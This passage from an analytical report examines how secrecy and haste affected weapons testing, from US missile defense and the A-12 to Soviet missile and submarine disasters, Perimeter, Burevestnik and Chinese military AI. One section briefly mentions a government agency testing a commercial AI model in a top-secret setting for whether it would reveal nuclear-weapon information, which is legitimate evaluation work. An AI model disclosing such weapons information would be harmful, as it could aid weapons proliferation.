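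Congress, which had insisted on strict tests for the Bradley, mostly went along. In the fiscal 2004 defense law, it allowed the agency to spend research funds on fielding. A year later it ordered the Pentagon to set criteria for operationally realistic tests, but it did not require those tests to come before deployment.

The administration argued that some protection was better than none, and that engineers needed real silos in realistic locations to test the system properly. The first argument is strong if the main danger is that the system may not work, because a city is no worse off with an interceptor that misses than with no interceptor. It is weaker if a president who trusts the system takes greater risks in a crisis. Thomas Christie, then director of the operational test office, warned that it was unclear what the tests would have demonstrated by the time the system became operational.

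The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. In the next two tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptors failed to launch. An interceptor of the type in the silos first hit a target in September 2006, and none was tested against a target with intercontinental range until May 2017. By December 2023 the program had hit its targets in 12 of 20 attempts, including 7 of 12 attempts since Bush's decision. These figures leave out a 2007 test in which the target missile failed.

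The interceptors hit their targets in 12 of 20 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 36 to 81 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That range is valid only if the tests resemble a real attack and the interceptors have stayed the same. Both conditions are doubtful, because the crews usually knew roughly when a test would take place and engineers changed the hardware several times.

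Commanders could compensate for a modest success rate by firing several interceptors at each warhead. If each has a 60 percent chance of hitting, and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeds is 1 − 0.4^4, or about 97 percent. But the Eastport group's argument relied on the same assumption of independence, and interceptors that share a design fault can fail together. In 2008 the agency began fielding a redesigned kill vehicle that had never hit a target, and it failed both of its tests in 2010. Engineers traced the second failure to vibration that disturbed the guidance unit, and the other new kill vehicles had the same fault. Until the new design first hit a target in June 2014, firing four of them at a warhead might have given little more protection than firing one.

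## Secrecy: what it protects and what it hides

Critics can count how often the homeland interceptors miss in tests because the Missile Defense Agency announces the results. Armed forces disclose much less about weapons that depend on surprise, often with good reason. But hiding a weapon's faults from an enemy can also hide them from people who would have fixed them.

### Why states hide weapons

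Most weapons still work after an enemy learns about them, but *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) discusses some that may not. In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret because the Soviets could respond by making their submarines quieter. A spy ring later revealed the secret, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability it had lost.

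A test report can show an enemy how to defeat a military system. It might record the altitude below which a radar loses its target, or the paint pattern that makes an image classifier mistake a tank for a bus. The system's advantage lasts only until the opponent builds a counter, so each extra month of secrecy has some military value.

Secrecy can also weaken deterrence, because a weapon can't deter a rival who has never heard of it. *Selective Disclosure*, a report from the Washington think tank CSBA, quotes Reagan's science adviser George Keyworth as saying, "There's no deterrence in a black program." The report adds that a rival who underestimates American forces may be more willing to attack them, and that technological surprise has rarely, if ever, decided a war.

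*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) suggests that officials first ask how easily they could replace a capability and how easily the opponent could counter it. It argues that states are more likely to reveal a capability they could replace, especially if they doubt that the adversary can respond. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a program called CANOPY WING to interfere with Soviet military command systems, including those for nuclear forces. The program was valuable in war and apparently easy to defeat, so hiding it was an obvious choice. By contrast, after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the Reagan administration revealed that it had intercepted Soviet air defense communications. It had other ways of listening, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was slow to change its procedures.

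Officials may also be able to reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it does it. In the 1980s the United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that stealth aircraft worked, but fed it false technical details. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft.

These criteria consider the enemy but not how secrecy affects the weapon itself. Holmes (2020), reviewing the 2020 article in *Article Review 145*, objects that a very secret weapon is likely to disappoint in battle if its users never practice with it under realistic conditions. Green and Long describe a similar problem among planners. Even in classified war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret programs, so the organizers ask them to assume that certain weapons exist and will work. One American wargamer called these weapons "magic pixie dust". Officers who train this way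 may come to rely on a weapon without knowing where it fails.

### What testers lose

Every person added to a special access program is another possible leak, so managers have a reason to limit the number of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 percent chance of noticing a serious fault, independently of the others. Three reviewers would all miss it 34 percent of the time, and ten would all miss it about 3 percent. Colleagues who share training and assumptions tend to miss the same things, so adding one outsider may help catch more faults than adding several insiders.

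Reviewers also need something to compare their results with. If a new aircraft is 5 percent over its planned weight halfway through development, an engineer needs to know how other aircraft stood at the same stage to judge how alarming that is. People in one secret program often can't see the records of another.

Finally, secrecy leaves engineers with fewer people to tell when their managers ignore a danger. An engineer in an open program can go to an inspector, a member of Congress or a journalist, but one in a special access program cannot go to a journalist, and few inspectors or members of Congress have clearance to hear the details.

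Defenders of secret programs argue that small, trusted teams build better weapons faster when fewer people interfere. Of two stealth aircraft programs run under similar secrecy rules, the F-117 succeeded and the A-12 failed.

### The F-117 and the A-12

Lockheed began the F-117 program with two small demonstrators, known as Have Blue. Both crashed, though the pilots survived. The first production aircraft crashed on takeoff in April 1982 because its flight controls were wired incorrectly, and the test pilot was badly hurt. The Air Force nevertheless had 59 F-117s in service by the end of the Cold War, according to Tomes. They bombed Baghdad in 1991 without losing an aircraft.

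The Air Force did not admit that the F-117 stealth fighter existed until November 1988. Until then, pilots flew it almost entirely at night to keep it from being seen. Two of them died in crashes, in 1986 and 1987. Fatigue and disorientation in the dark may have contributed. If so, secrecy made the aircraft more dangerous to fly.

The Navy's A-12, a stealth attack aircraft for carriers, was a special access program from the start. In January 1988 General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas agreed to develop it and build eight test aircraft for at most $4.8 billion, with a first flight planned for June 1990. The Pentagon's cost analysts normally checked the data on contracts this large. Abba (2026), who was one of those analysts, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* that the program's classification shut them out.

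The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991) describe a series of warnings from some of the people with access to the program that its cost would exceed the contract's ceiling.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| March and July 1989 | A Navy analyst estimated that cost could exceed the ceiling by up to $200 million | The program manager used a lower figure in his reports |
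| October 1989 | The Pentagon comptroller's staff projected an excess of $500 million | The staff withdrew their draft after the Navy secretary and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed |
| March 1990 | Gary Christle, a Pentagon analyst, projected an excess of at least $1 billion | Betti relied on assurances from the Navy and the contractors |
| May 1990 | The contractors told the program manager that they would very probably exceed the ceiling | Navy officers decided not to tell the service's acquisition chief |

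In the last case, Rear Admiral John Calvert, who supervised the program, did not want to bring the acquisition chief a problem without a solution, because "he may give me a solution I may not like". He told the program manager to reduce a planned briefing to a two-page paper. The paper was then cut to one page, and Calvert told the manager not to bring it to the meeting. On May 31 the Navy ordered six production aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day the contractors formally told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the extra cost, and that the aircraft would not meet some of its requirements.

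Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had assured Congress in April that the program was sound, but he refused to rescue it, and the Navy canceled the contract on January 7, 1991. The government had spent almost $2.7 billion on it, according to GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1991). No A-12 had flown, and by then the Navy expected the contract to cost $7.5 billion if the companies finished the work.

Some of the harm from secrecy came from mundane security rules. According to Aviation Week (1990), the program office skipped a report that Navy headquarters normally received, because the software for preparing it was on a computer in a building without clearance. In January 1990 a team of Pentagon cost reviewers visited General Dynamics and had to leave their notes with the company for a security check. One set disappeared, and the company later decided that it had contained nothing classified. The Department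 of Defense Inspector General questioned any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' work.

However, secrecy does not explain the whole failure. The people who ignored or withheld warnings had all the clearances they needed. Chester Paul Beach, the lawyer who led the Navy's inquiry, concluded that the existing controls could have identified the problems if officials had operated them properly. Abba adds that the program's analysts had read the trends correctly but managers did not rely on their reports.

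Secrecy mattered more because it delayed an independent opinion and then made that opinion easier to dismiss. The A-12 program's classification had kept Christle out, and he first saw its data on March 26, 1990. He compared them with the records of earlier aircraft at similar points in development and reached his estimate within a day or two. Betti respected him but considered him a "new kid on the block" on the A-12 because of that late start.

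Several differences between the aircraft help explain the results. Lockheed flew demonstrators first, so some faults caused crashes that nobody in the program could explain away, whereas the A-12's faults led to late drawings and rising costs, which an optimistic manager could reinterpret. The A-12's builders had too little experience with the composite materials it needed, yet they allowed nine months between design and assembly instead of the usual fourteen. They were reluctant to share technology because they were also competing against each other to build an Air Force fighter. They also had reason not to be frank, because under their fixed-price contract the government would reduce its regular payments to them if anyone forecast an overrun.

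The A-12 contractors later claimed that the government had known more about stealth than it told them. If so, secrecy kept them from applying lessons from earlier stealth programs to the A-12. In 2011 the Supreme Court declined to resolve the claim because courts could not examine it without exposing military secrets.

The RAND study *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs* (Smith, Shulman and Leonard, 1996) examines whether ordinary programs should copy the F-117's acquisition strategy. It describes the F-117's special circumstances as unlikely to recur in full, but recommends giving managers of other programs more authority. The A-12 program shows the danger in that advice, since its managers used their authority to withhold bad news.

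Two famous aircraft can't show how secret programs usually turn out, especially when many others remain secret. The A-12 also failed on cost, schedule and performance, before it could hurt anyone. A manager who can hide an overrun could presumably hide a safety fault in the same way, but nobody found that the A-12's managers had done so. Christle also didn't suffer for being right. Betti resigned, but before leaving he had signed Christle's nomination for a presidential award. The Navy secretary forced one admiral to retire and reassigned another. The program manager lost his post but stayed on the promotion list for admiral.

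### A deception plan aimed at Moscow

Officials in the A-12 program misled their superiors to protect the aircraft. A state that plans to mislead a rival about a test may also find it hard to keep its own legislature properly informed.

In 1983 and 1984 the Army flew four tests of an interceptor meant to destroy a warhead by colliding with it. The Army announced that the fourth, in June 1984, had succeeded, and supporters of Reagan's missile defense program cited it as evidence the technology could work. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, former officials and scientists alleged in 1993 that the test had been part of a deception program and that the organizers had rigged it to secure money from Congress. One military officer said the program "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" but that somebody had "used it improperly".

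Congress asked its auditors to investigate. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that the Pentagon had planned to influence what Soviet leaders thought of American defenses by making near misses look like hits. The plan was in place for the first two tests but did not affect their outcomes, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. Some of the deception equipment stayed on the target but did not interfere with the interceptor.

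The auditors also concluded that the fourth test was a real hit. The interceptor had steered with its own infrared sensor instead of following a beacon on the target, and the collision had destroyed the target without help from an explosive charge. They found no evidence that the Pentagon had deceived Congress about whether the technology was feasible.

But the Pentagon had never told Congress about the plan, or that engineers had made the target easier for the infrared sensor to see. GAO considered altering the target reasonable because the engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. That is a fair defense of an early experiment, where engineers first need to know whether the interceptor can hit anything. But members of Congress deciding whether to fund a much larger program still needed to know that the test had been easier than it looked.

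The deception plan would have created a worse problem if it had worked. If an interceptor had narrowly missed and the target had exploded anyway, the Pentagon could have told Congress the truth and risked a leak to Moscow, or let Congress believe the interceptor had hit. A government that fakes a result to deceive a rival still has to tell its own decision-makers the real one, but it may not be able to safely tell everyone who votes on funding.

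### Accident reports the designers didn't see

Nuclear weapons designers sometimes knew too little about what happened to their weapons after the military received them. *Command and Control* (2013), Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear weapons accidents, describes how military secrecy kept many accident reports even from the engineers responsible for weapon safety. A Sandia study counted about 1,200 weapons involved in significant accidents and incidents between 1950 and early 1968, though many of these events were minor. The Pentagon's public list for 1950 to 1980 contains 32 accidents.

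The armed services had some reason to keep accidents secret from the public. Reports could reveal where the weapons were and alarm the allies who hosted them. These reasons hardly applied to a Sandia engineer who had the right clearance and already knew how the bombs worked.

Bob Peurifoy, who had added the acceleration switch to the W49 warhead, took charge of weapon development at Sandia in 1973 and read the classified reports on the most serious accidents. The following year, Sandia urged the government to improve or retire older weapons that might not be safe in a crash or fire. Sandia's engineers had developed their design with strong and weak links before Peurifoy read the reports, but the reports gave him a reason to press for it in weapons already in service, because he now knew how often such weapons had burned, fallen or been in crashes.

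Officials did not act quickly even when they had better information. The Pentagon, for example, long delayed acting on the SRAM-A missile. The public might have pressed officials to move faster, but it could not read Parker Jones's memorandum on the Goldsboro accident until 2013.

### AI on classified networks

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 has a classified annex, and he told officials to accelerate the special initiatives described in such annexes along with the public projects. He also wanted leading AI models available to Pentagon staff at every classification level, according to the Department of War memorandum. The secret initiatives may have stricter tests than the public ones, or hardly any, and outsiders cannot tell which.

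In one respect, Hegseth reduced secrecy inside the Pentagon. He authorized the Chief Digital and AI Office to order the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses the office's request for data has seven days to justify the refusal. Hegseth intended this access to help people build and use AI, but it could also let testers make the kind of outside comparison that Christle made for the A-12.

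A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can usually look for misuse and strange behavior, then correct the model. If the government runs the model on a classified network with no connection to the internet, the company may see nothing unless officials share records or give its engineers clearance. If the model invents coordinates in an intelligence summary, for example, and the record of that error stays secret, the developer may leave the same fault in the model's next version. Weapons designers were in a similar position when they worked without the accident reports.

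*The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation* (Johansen and Kruck, 2025) argues that governments depend on private experts for military AI, but that tighter control over those experts makes their knowledge less useful. Secrecy is one form of control, and it may shut out the people who know most about how a model fails.

Green and Long's questions about replacing and countering a capability suggest different levels of secrecy for different parts of a military AI system. The new commercial models that the Pentagon wants are also released to the public, so a rival can study the public version and look for inputs that confuse it. Keeping a general weakness in such a model secret mostly hides the weakness from American users. Secrecy protects more when the Pentagon has trained the model further on classified data or connected it to particular sensors. An enemy can't easily test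 that version, so a list of the images that fool it would be very useful.

Whether to let outsiders test the secret version depends on both the faults they might find and the harm a leak would do. Suppose a targeting model has a 50 percent chance of having a dangerous fault, and its developers would find such a fault 40 percent of the time. Adding outside testers would raise that to 60 percent, reducing the chance of fielding a faulty model from 30 percent to 20 percent. If admitting them adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a serious leak, it is worthwhile unless the leak would do more than ten times as much harm as the fault. Officials can't measure these quantities precisely, but they can at least avoid treating any risk of a leak as decisive.

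The outsiders can have security clearances. Federal law gives the director of the Pentagon's operational test office access to all the department's records and data that the director considers necessary for the job. But the office needs cleared staff who understand machine learning systems to use that right, and Hegseth's cuts left it with fewer people.

In 2024 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, tested a commercial model, Anthropic's Claude, in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal information that might help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency's specialists could judge answers that Anthropic's staff lacked the secret knowledge to assess, and they could do so without publishing anything. Whether a model is fit to choose targets is a much broader question, but a similar team could test a targeting model, provided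 that its members reported to someone outside the program and could see how other models had performed on the same task.

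## How adversaries responded, and what risks they took

Soviet planners could not read American test reports, so they often had to assume that American weapons worked. In the early 1960s, for example, they presumably did not know that many Polaris warheads would have been duds. If fear of a decisive American lead made them cut their own tests, the offsets also caused Soviet accidents that American testers could not prevent. A Soviet accident is evidence of this only if officials skipped a precaution to catch up and would probably have taken it otherwise.

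### The R-16 missile

In 1960 the only Soviet intercontinental missile was Sergei Korolev's R-7, which had proved a poor weapon. His rival Mikhail Yangel was developing the R-16, which burned propellants that crews could store at ordinary temperatures. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, the R-16 was meant to counter the American Atlas, and work was ahead of schedule for a first launch in July 1961. Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet strategic missile forces, then moved the launch to an earlier date. He and Yangel wanted to give Nikita Khrushchev a successful flight by November 7, 1960, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

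RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* reconstructs what happened from documents and survivors' accounts. In September Yangel sent the first missile to the launch site at Tyuratam, in Kazakhstan, with many technical problems still unsolved. Crews fueled it on October 23. The safety rules required all nonessential people to leave the pad by then, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. The general in charge of the site did not feel able to enforce them against Nedelin, his superior. The crews soon found propellant leaking at more than 140 drops a minute, a rate the managers judged acceptable.

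That evening a technician sent a command to burst membranes in the second stage's pipes. Because of faults in the control panel, it burst membranes in the first stage instead. Those membranes kept the corrosive propellant away from the engines, and without them the missile could stay fueled for no more than two days. No procedure existed for draining it, and draining it would have made it useless for another attempt. The site commander later said that his team had proposed draining it anyway and that his superiors refused. Engineers therefore made repairs on a fully fueled missile.

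The next day they ran several tests at once to save time. They left one device, which switches on the missile's systems in sequence, in the position it would reach after a launch. They had already turned on the batteries and burst the second stage's membranes. When somebody reset the device to zero, it opened a valve as it moved, and the second-stage engine fired into the fuel tank below. This happened half an hour before the planned launch, when about 250 people were near the missile, including Nedelin, who was sitting less than 20 meters away.

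Official records list 92 deaths. *Challenge to Apollo*, Asif Siddiqi's NASA history of the Soviet space program, puts the toll at 126 and notes estimates as high as 165. Yangel survived because he had gone to smoke a cigarette.

Investigators blamed overconfident managers and a control system fault, missed in earlier tests, that allowed the engine to fire during preparations. An unhurried team would have drained the missile or cleared the pad, and far fewer people would have died, though haste did not create the fault. The investigators recommended more tests and better safety measures but also wanted launches to resume in November. Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash. Officials at first refused even to tell the local hospital which chemical had poisoned its patients.

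### The submarine K-19

K-19 was the Soviet Navy's first nuclear-powered ballistic missile submarine. According to *The Widowmaker*, a US National Security Agency history in Cryptologic Almanac, it was part of an effort to counter the large American lead in nuclear forces and match the Polaris submarines. It entered service on November 12, 1960, three days before the first Polaris patrol, but it was a poor match for them because its three missiles had a range of only 300 nautical miles.

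*Accidents in Nuclear Ships* (Ølgaard, 1996) collects Russian and Western accounts of the submarine's reactor problems. During an early test of one reactor, the pressure gauges failed and the pressure reached about 400 atmospheres in pipes designed for 200. The captain, who was in charge of the test, did not report this, so nobody made the necessary repairs. In February 1961 a reactor lost pressure for no known reason. The submarine still joined a large naval exercise that June.

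On July 4 a pipe cracked and one reactor lost its cooling water. The reactor shut down automatically, but radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat, at first more than 4 megawatts, or about 6 or 7 percent of the reactor's full power of 70 megawatts. According to some accounts, the builders had left out an emergency cooling system to avoid delaying the submarine. According to another, the submarine had such a system but it failed.

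The crew took pipes from other equipment, including the weapons, and welded them into a line from the drinking water supply to the reactor. They worked in teams of three for five to ten minutes at a time, protected only by gas masks and raincoats. The fuel reached 800°C before the new system cooled it. Seven men died within about ten days and an eighth within three months. Some Western estimates put the eventual toll at 22 or 30, out of a crew of 139.

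Soviet authorities kept the 1961 submarine accident secret until 1990, according to Mikhail Gorbachev, who nominated the crew for the Nobel Peace Prize. In a letter quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Gorbachev Nominates 1961 Soviet Sub Crew for Nobel Prize* (2006), he argued that the United States might have mistaken an explosion aboard for an attack. His argument is speculative, because a reactor that loses its coolant can cause a steam explosion but not a nuclear detonation.

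### Catching up or trouble at home

Both projects were urgent because the United States was ahead. Days before the planned R-16 launch, Khrushchev told the United Nations that Soviet factories were producing strategic rockets "like sausages from a machine". This was false for intercontinental missiles, and he needed the R-16 to make it true.

Domestic causes explain more of what went wrong on the launch pad. The November 7 deadline came from the Soviet political calendar. Yangel was eager to show what his engineers could do because Khrushchev had lost faith in Korolev and now regarded Yangel as the country's best missile builder. Nedelin chaired the commission that supervised the launch and also commanded the officers who should have ordered him off the pad.

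Soviet leaders were also racing the Americans with Vostok, Korolev's piloted spacecraft. In September 1960 Korolev and ten colleagues signed a plan that, according to *Challenge to Apollo*, showed remarkable concern for the pilot's safety. It listed backups for each major system and rejected the missile industry's usual management practices because failure was unacceptable. Soviet leaders had approved a piloted flight for December, in time to beat the American Mercury program, but they postponed it after the R-16 explosion. Two test flights went wrong that December, and two succeeded in March 1961 before Yuri Gagarin flew in April. A cosmonaut's death would have ruined the propaganda victory that Vostok was meant to win, whereas Yangel could replace a missile that exploded in secret.

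Soviet submarines kept having accidents long after the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear weapons. After discarding doubtful reports, Ølgaard counted 35 accidents and incidents on Soviet or Russian nuclear ships, 5 on American ships and 1 on a French ship. He warned that Western cases might be missing, and the Soviet Union also built more nuclear submarines than the United States did. But his list includes uncontrolled chain reactions in Soviet reactors in 1965, 1968, 1970, 1980 and 1985, all during refueling or other work on reactors that were shut down. Haste to match Polaris can't explain the last two, but weak supervision and a habit of hiding mistakes can explain both them and the unreported pressure test on K-19.

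The first offset therefore probably lowered Soviet standards for a few urgent weapons, much as volunteers in the race experiment sometimes took more risk when they fell behind. Soviet testers already had little power to object. The United States had its own unproven missiles and warheads in these years, but someone there would at least have had the authority to remove a senior officer who sat beside a leaking missile.

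### How Soviet theorists read precision weapons

The second offset alarmed Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984. In a May 1984 interview with the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, he said that long-range guided weapons, unmanned aircraft and new electronic control systems could make conventional weapons at least ten times as destructive, which would bring them close to weapons of mass destruction.

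Soviet theorists called the combination of sensors, computers and guided missiles a "reconnaissance-strike complex". It threatened the Soviet plan for a war in Europe, in which waves of armor would follow one another to the front. If an airborne radar could find the later waves while they were still far from the front, and missiles could reach them within minutes, the first wave would have to fight alone.

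Ogarkov had little he could rush into service. The American journalist Leslie Gelb, who met him in 1983, recalled him saying that the Soviet Union could not match the quality of American arms for a generation or two. Ogarkov explained that modern weapons depended on computers, and the Soviet Defense Ministry did not have one in every office. He pressed for more spending on advanced conventional weapons, disagreed with the political leadership and lost his post in September 1984. Unlike Nedelin, who had an existing missile to hurry, Ogarkov needed an electronics industry that the Soviet Union did not have. His case fits the prediction in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard with poor technology will wait.

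### Warning satellites, RYAN and Perimeter

The best-known risks the Soviet Union took in the early 1980s mainly concerned nuclear attack, so American precision weapons do not explain all of them.

| Soviet response | Dates | What it mainly answered | Risk the Soviet Union accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance-strike complexes | Late 1970s and 1980s | American guided conventional weapons, the core of the second offset | Little sign of hasty fielding |
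| Early-warning satellites | First launched in 1972, on duty in 1982 | American long-range nuclear missiles | Reliance on satellites with known faults |
| RYAN | Began in 1981 | Fear of a surprise nuclear attack, increasingly from missiles in Europe | Alarming reports that nobody could verify |
| Perimeter | Approved in 1974, on duty in 1985 | Nuclear missiles that could kill Soviet leaders before they gave an order | Partial automation of retaliation |

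The satellites were supposed to detect the hot exhaust of missiles rising from the United States. Only seven of the first 13, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The Soviet Union nevertheless connected the satellites to the command system for its nuclear forces in 1982, which for the first time gave its leaders a realistic option of launching before American warheads arrived.

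Just after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the control center south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he knew that the system was new and still had faults. Ground radars detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had registered as missile exhaust. The system's designers had tried to avoid such glare by having the satellites view the missile fields at a shallow angle, so that a missile would appear against black space, but that night the sun, clouds and satellite were aligned so that the reflection reached the satellite's sensors.

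Petrov had no launch authority, and his superiors might well have doubted the alarm too. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, Podvig (2002) judged that the system seemed able to detect a massive attack but could not reliably detect individual launches.

A faulty sensor is more dangerous when its users already fear an attack. Suppose the satellites gave a false alarm once in 1,000 nights, and the chance of a real attack on any night was 1 in 100,000. Only about 1 percent of their alarms would be real. An officer who thought the nightly chance of attack was 1 in 1,000 would have to consider the same alarm as likely to be real as false.

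RYAN, a Russian abbreviation for "nuclear missile attack", tended to increase that fear. Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, launched the program in May 1981 to find early signs that the United States was preparing to strike first. Officers abroad had to report signs such as unusual movements of officials, lights on late in government buildings and changes at blood banks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that his colleagues often sent alarming reports they did not believe because Moscow had asked for them. Those reports made Moscow more alarmed, and it asked for more.

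The KGB also used a computer model to compare Soviet and American power. According to a 1990 review by the US president's intelligence advisory board, the model set American power at 100. Its users thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 or above and in grave danger at 40. By 1984 the score was about 45. Nobody could test whether the score predicted an American attack, so the fear it quantified might have had no basis.

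NATO had decided in December 1979 to put new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe, partly in answer to Soviet SS-20 missiles. Soviet officials particularly feared one of them, the Pershing II, which they thought could reach Moscow in a few minutes. American officials said it lacked the range. The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983, two months after Petrov's false alarm. The missile carried a nuclear warhead but used radar guidance in the last part of its flight, so it combined the old nuclear threat with the accuracy that worried Ogarkov. The second offset seems to have contributed to the fear, but nuclear missiles were its main source.

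Perimeter was a Soviet system for retaliating if an American attack killed the country's leaders. The leaders could switch it on during a crisis, before any attack. If it then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and lost contact with the General Staff, authority to retaliate would pass to a few officers in a protected bunker. They could launch special rockets that would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the remaining missiles.

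Rendall and colleagues cite this "dead hand" as a precedent for automating launch decisions, which they think might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The precedent is only partial because, by most accounts, Soviet officials considered a fully automatic version and rejected it. Perimeter may also have made a mistaken war less likely, because a leader who trusts that his forces can retaliate after his death has less reason to act on a warning that may be false. But the officers in the bunker would have had to rely on sensors that nobody could test in a real nuclear attack.

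### A cruise missile with a reactor

In March 2018 President Vladimir Putin announced several new nuclear weapons and presented them as a reply to American missile defense. The United States had withdrawn in 2002 from the treaty that limited such defenses. One of the weapons was Burevestnik, a cruise missile powered by a small nuclear reactor. In principle it could fly for many hours at low altitude and approach the United States from a direction where no interceptor could reach it.

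On August 8, 2019, an explosion at a naval test site near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed five employees of the Russian nuclear agency Rosatom. According to some reports, two members of the armed forces also died. Radiation in Severodvinsk, a nearby city of about 180,000 people, briefly rose to as much as 16 times its normal level. Rosatom said its staff had been working on an "isotope power source" for a rocket engine. That October, an American diplomat told a United Nations committee that a nuclear reaction had occurred while a crew was recovering a Burevestnik from the seabed, where it had lain since a failed test in early 2018. The Russian weather service had identified short-lived radioactive isotopes after the explosion, which also suggests that a reactor was involved.

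Testing the Burevestnik is riskier than testing an ordinary cruise missile because each failure may leave a damaged reactor in the sea. Doctors in Arkhangelsk later complained that nobody had told them their patients were contaminated, much as the military had withheld information from doctors at Tyuratam in 1960. Russia continued the program, and in October 2025 its top general told Putin that a Burevestnik had flown 14,000 kilometers in about 15 hours.

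American missile defense gave Russia a reason to build such a weapon, though not an urgent one. In 2019 the United States had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, enough to engage 11 incoming warheads if commanders fired four at each. Russia had about 1,500 warheads deployed on long-range forces. Russian planners had better reason to fear a much larger defense in the future, especially one that had to stop only the few Russian missiles left after an American first strike. Putin also had a domestic motive, because he gave his speech less than three weeks before a presidential election.

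The weapon is part of a wider Russian response to American conventional strength. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* compares Russia's greater reliance on nuclear weapons to the first American offset. A state that copies this strategy also takes on its accident risks.

### China's search for weak points

Chinese planners studied the American victory over Iraq in 1991 and concluded that they should not try to match the United States weapon for weapon. Their alarm grew in 1996, when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan during a crisis. In Manea's *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (2025), Bajraktari explains that American forces have exploitable weaknesses because they fight "away games" and need foreign bases, a long period of undisturbed preparation, and satellites to coordinate the operation. China and Russia built missiles to hit the bases, ports, and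 carriers from the first day of a war. They also invested in air defenses, jamming, cyberattacks, and anti-satellite weapons.

Bajraktari is an American advocate of new offsets, but many of the weapons he describes are easy to observe. China seems to have been willing to field one of them, the DF-21D, before proving it. In December 2010 the American commander in the Pacific said that this ballistic missile, designed to hit aircraft carriers, had reached an early operational stage, but that the United States had not seen a full test over water. The first reported test against a moving ship at sea took place in August 2020. China may have run good tests on land that outsiders did not recognize. Even an unproven missile could make American admirals keep their carriers farther away, just as Assault Breaker worried Soviet generals before it worked.

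China accepted a different risk in January 2007, when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites with a missile. The test was a fairly direct response to American dependence on satellites. The collision scattered more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track from the ground, and many are still in orbit. They endanger every country's satellites, including China's, though most of the potential harm falls on other countries. After strong foreign criticism, China continued to test similar missiles but did not destroy another satellite.

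Corruption may undermine Chinese weapons more than haste does. In January 2024, Bloomberg reported American intelligence findings that some Chinese missiles contained water instead of fuel and that the lids on some silos did not open properly. These details are hard to confirm, but China's leaders had already removed several senior officers of the force that operates the missiles.

### Intelligentized warfare and doubts about AI

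Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into mechanization, "informatization" and "intelligentization". Informatization means connecting forces through digital networks. Intelligentization means using AI throughout those forces, to interpret sensor data, advise commanders, direct groups of drones and disrupt the enemy's decisions. China's 2019 defense white paper described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In a 2017 CNAS report, *Battlefield Singularity*, Elsa Kania traced part of China's interest in military AI to its officers' close study of American programs, including the Third Offset.

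Many Chinese officers have openly discussed AI's faults, which suggests that the offset has not made them reckless. In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese journal articles on military AI and found complaints about poor data, vulnerable networks, weak testing methods and systems that commanders could not safely trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have little combat data for training or checking models. In July 2025 a commentary in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's newspaper, warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately and called for research on the legal and ethical problems.

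These writers don't decide what the armed forces buy, and some may describe obstacles to get money for removing them. The Chinese Communist Party might also not want to delegate decisions to a machine, because it insists on political control of the armed forces. But its leaders have often complained that officers lack the skills for modern war, and leaders who distrust their officers' judgment may be tempted to rely on a machine's instead.

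Purchasing records show that China's military is acting on its interest in AI. In a 2025 study, CSET researchers examined nearly 3,000 notices of AI-related military contracts that China awarded in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defense companies remained important, but many suppliers were newer firms without obvious state ownership. The Chinese military, like the Pentagon, is therefore buying from companies that may know little about how soldiers will use their products. The notices don't show how thoroughly the military tested the systems it bought.

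Rendall and colleagues write that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the early nuclear arms race. They also cite China's public conduct, but that could look the same if China had a secret program.

American talk of a race could change Chinese policy. President Trump's June 2026 promise of a decisive and enduring AI advantage gives Chinese officials a reason to hurry, whatever they intended before. Soviet analysts could count American missiles, but Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong. A Chinese planner might therefore greatly overestimate the American lead, as the users of the KGB's model may have done. There is not yet good public evidence that China has cut its military AI testing in response.

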